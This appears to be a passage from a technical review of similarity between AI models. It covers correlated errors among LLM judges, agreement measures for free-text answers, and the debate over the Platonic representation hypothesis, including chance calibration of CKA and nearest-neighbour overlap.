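In 12 pairs of a weak supervisor model and a stronger student, training on the supervisor's labels helped the student more on tasks where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models.

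Most models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found substantial error correlation in newer comparisons too, among open and frontier judges. The errors of their ten main judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, so the panel gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

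Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models. Possible causes include shared training, unstated grading conventions and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the paper's data cannot distinguish them.

### Mismatch between written answers

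Free-text answers have no fixed classes to compare, so measuring prediction mismatch requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. The simplest rule is that the strings must be identical. Goel and colleagues give a version of CAPA for this rule. Observed agreement is the share of identical answers, and expected agreement is a₁a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are here the two models' accuracies. This version has no term for matching errors because two independent models are very unlikely to produce the same wrong string. If two models are each 80% accurate and give identical answers to 70% of the questions, the score is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17.

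String matching works for short answers such as numbers. It fails for explanations, because two texts can make the same claim without sharing a sentence, or contradict each other while differing only by the word "not". A second language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but its own errors would affect the measured mismatch. Goel and colleagues limited their similarity scores to multiple-choice questions because existing measures of free text are too sensitive to wording and style.

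Numerical ratings avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted human ratings of the same pairs, and correlated the residuals between models. They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates.

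### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers with access to the hidden layers of large models can also ask whether those layers are becoming more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that they are. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on different data, for different tasks, and even on different kinds of input, such as images and text, converge towards the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and images and captions correspond to those shadows.

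One argument for the hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training models on more tasks should narrow the range of workable solutions. Larger models should also be more likely to be able to compute the best solution.

The main evidence uses mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which resembles the neighbour score of Ma and colleagues. This overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all n inputs. Unrelated representations have an expected score of k/(n − 1). Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by using images and their captions as the matching inputs.

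Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. They also compared language models with vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, and the more closely aligned ones tended to score higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

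The overlap is small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. The score was 0.135, meaning that the two models shared 1.35 of ten neighbours on average, whereas chance would give about 0.1 of ten. The hypothesis is about a trend towards a common representation, and Huh and colleagues accept that different senses may carry different information, which could prevent complete convergence.

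### Calibration against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this trend comes from the size of the models. Wider layers get higher CKA scores by chance when there are few inputs, and some layers in this comparison had eight times as many neurons as there were image–caption pairs. Depth has a separate effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

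To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. They use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores, and again keep the highest. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ at the level that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, while a perfect score stays at 1.

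They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbour overlap remained, but the trends in CKA and Procrustes mostly disappeared. A version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues infer that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which they say refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. Models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but models can have the same neighbourhoods and still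 differ in overall geometry.

The loss of the CKA trend may not show that global convergence is absent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, and therefore treats global convergence as an open question. Such calibration can hide real similarity. Suppose one pair of layers has an observed CKA of 0.40 and a chance threshold of 0.10, while a second pair scores 0.35 purely by chance. The threshold for the maximum is then at least about 0.35, which reduces the calibrated score to at most 0.08, whereas the first pair would have scored 0.33 if calibrated alone.

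### Structure and distance

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close pairs and ignores how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers all pairs but ignores distances.

Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model capability, and all 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance.

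You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They weighted each shared neighbour or link by

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost 0 for t = 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
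|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller t lowers every weight, so some loss is inevitable. The rise with capability also flattened as the tolerance became stricter, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between those inputs. They found the same pattern for videos and text.

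Much of the tree reflects local structure. If all distances differ, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an input to its nearest neighbour. This probably helps explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

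### How local are the neighbours?

Koepke and colleagues question whether the surviving evidence shows detailed agreement. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of an image of a car may be pictures of any vehicles, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the neighbours no longer match even though both choices are reasonable.

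Enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs reduced the overlap for k = 10 from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Overlap between two vision models or two language models also stayed stable in the larger collection, so the drop is not just an effect of having more candidates. The rise in overlap with language-model capability levelled off for recent models, and overlap fell when an image could have several valid captions.

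An overlap of 0.008 in a collection of 15 million is still far above chance. Defenders of convergence can reasonably take this as evidence of shared structure, and Koepke and colleagues agree that image and text models share broad categories. They object to calling this convergence to one representation, since identical representations would match at every level of detail. They also consider the local agreement that remained after calibration coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. Their criticism applies mainly to comparisons between images and text, and does not rule out closer convergence among vision models.

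Part of the dispute is about what "the same representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until its proponents specify which transformations count as harmless. Allowing any linear transformation can make convergence almost trivial on a small sample, while requiring all distances to match will generally rule it out for models with different widths and training objectives. Shi and colleagues similarly place the claim of full convergence at the top of an ordered set of criteria and neighbour overlap, the main evidence for that claim, near the bottom.

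### Mechanisms behind the scores

Calibration removes the similarity expected between unrelated representations, but not the similarity that arises because attributes correlate in the data. Suppose an image's neighbours in a network are all the images with the same hidden activation. Network F groups cows together, and network G groups grassy backgrounds together. On the training data, the average overlap between an image's neighbours in F and G is 0.98. Shuffling one network's images gives about 0.50, so the calibrated score is 0.96. On balanced data, the raw overlap is 0.50 and the calibrated score is 0. Many attributes also occur together in ordinary photographs and captions, so two models could agree on neighbours while relying on different attributes.

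*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection from the philosophy of mind, that alignment alone does not determine what a representation is about. It recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the representations of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on reasoning problems. Convergence was strongest on hard problems, where reasoning failed, and in layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes representations more different and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. But the score for untrained models may largely reflect the similarity of the inputs, as it did for the random networks of Cui and colleagues,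 so the lower score after training doesn't rule out that trained models have learned something in common. The study also varies the difficulty of the problems, which is not the same as breaking the link between a shortcut and the answer.

Shared errors are somewhat better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers are, because models can reach a correct answer in many ways. Goel and colleagues cite the argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. Inferring similar mechanisms from similar mistakes is less secure, because models that work differently may choose the same tempting wrong option, or be marked wrong for the same correct answer when the answer key is faulty.

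Changing the questions can reveal the cause of a shared error. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 language models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letter of the option rather than its content. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained when that model was excluded. On the original questions alone, the letter preference could have looked like a shared gap in knowledge.
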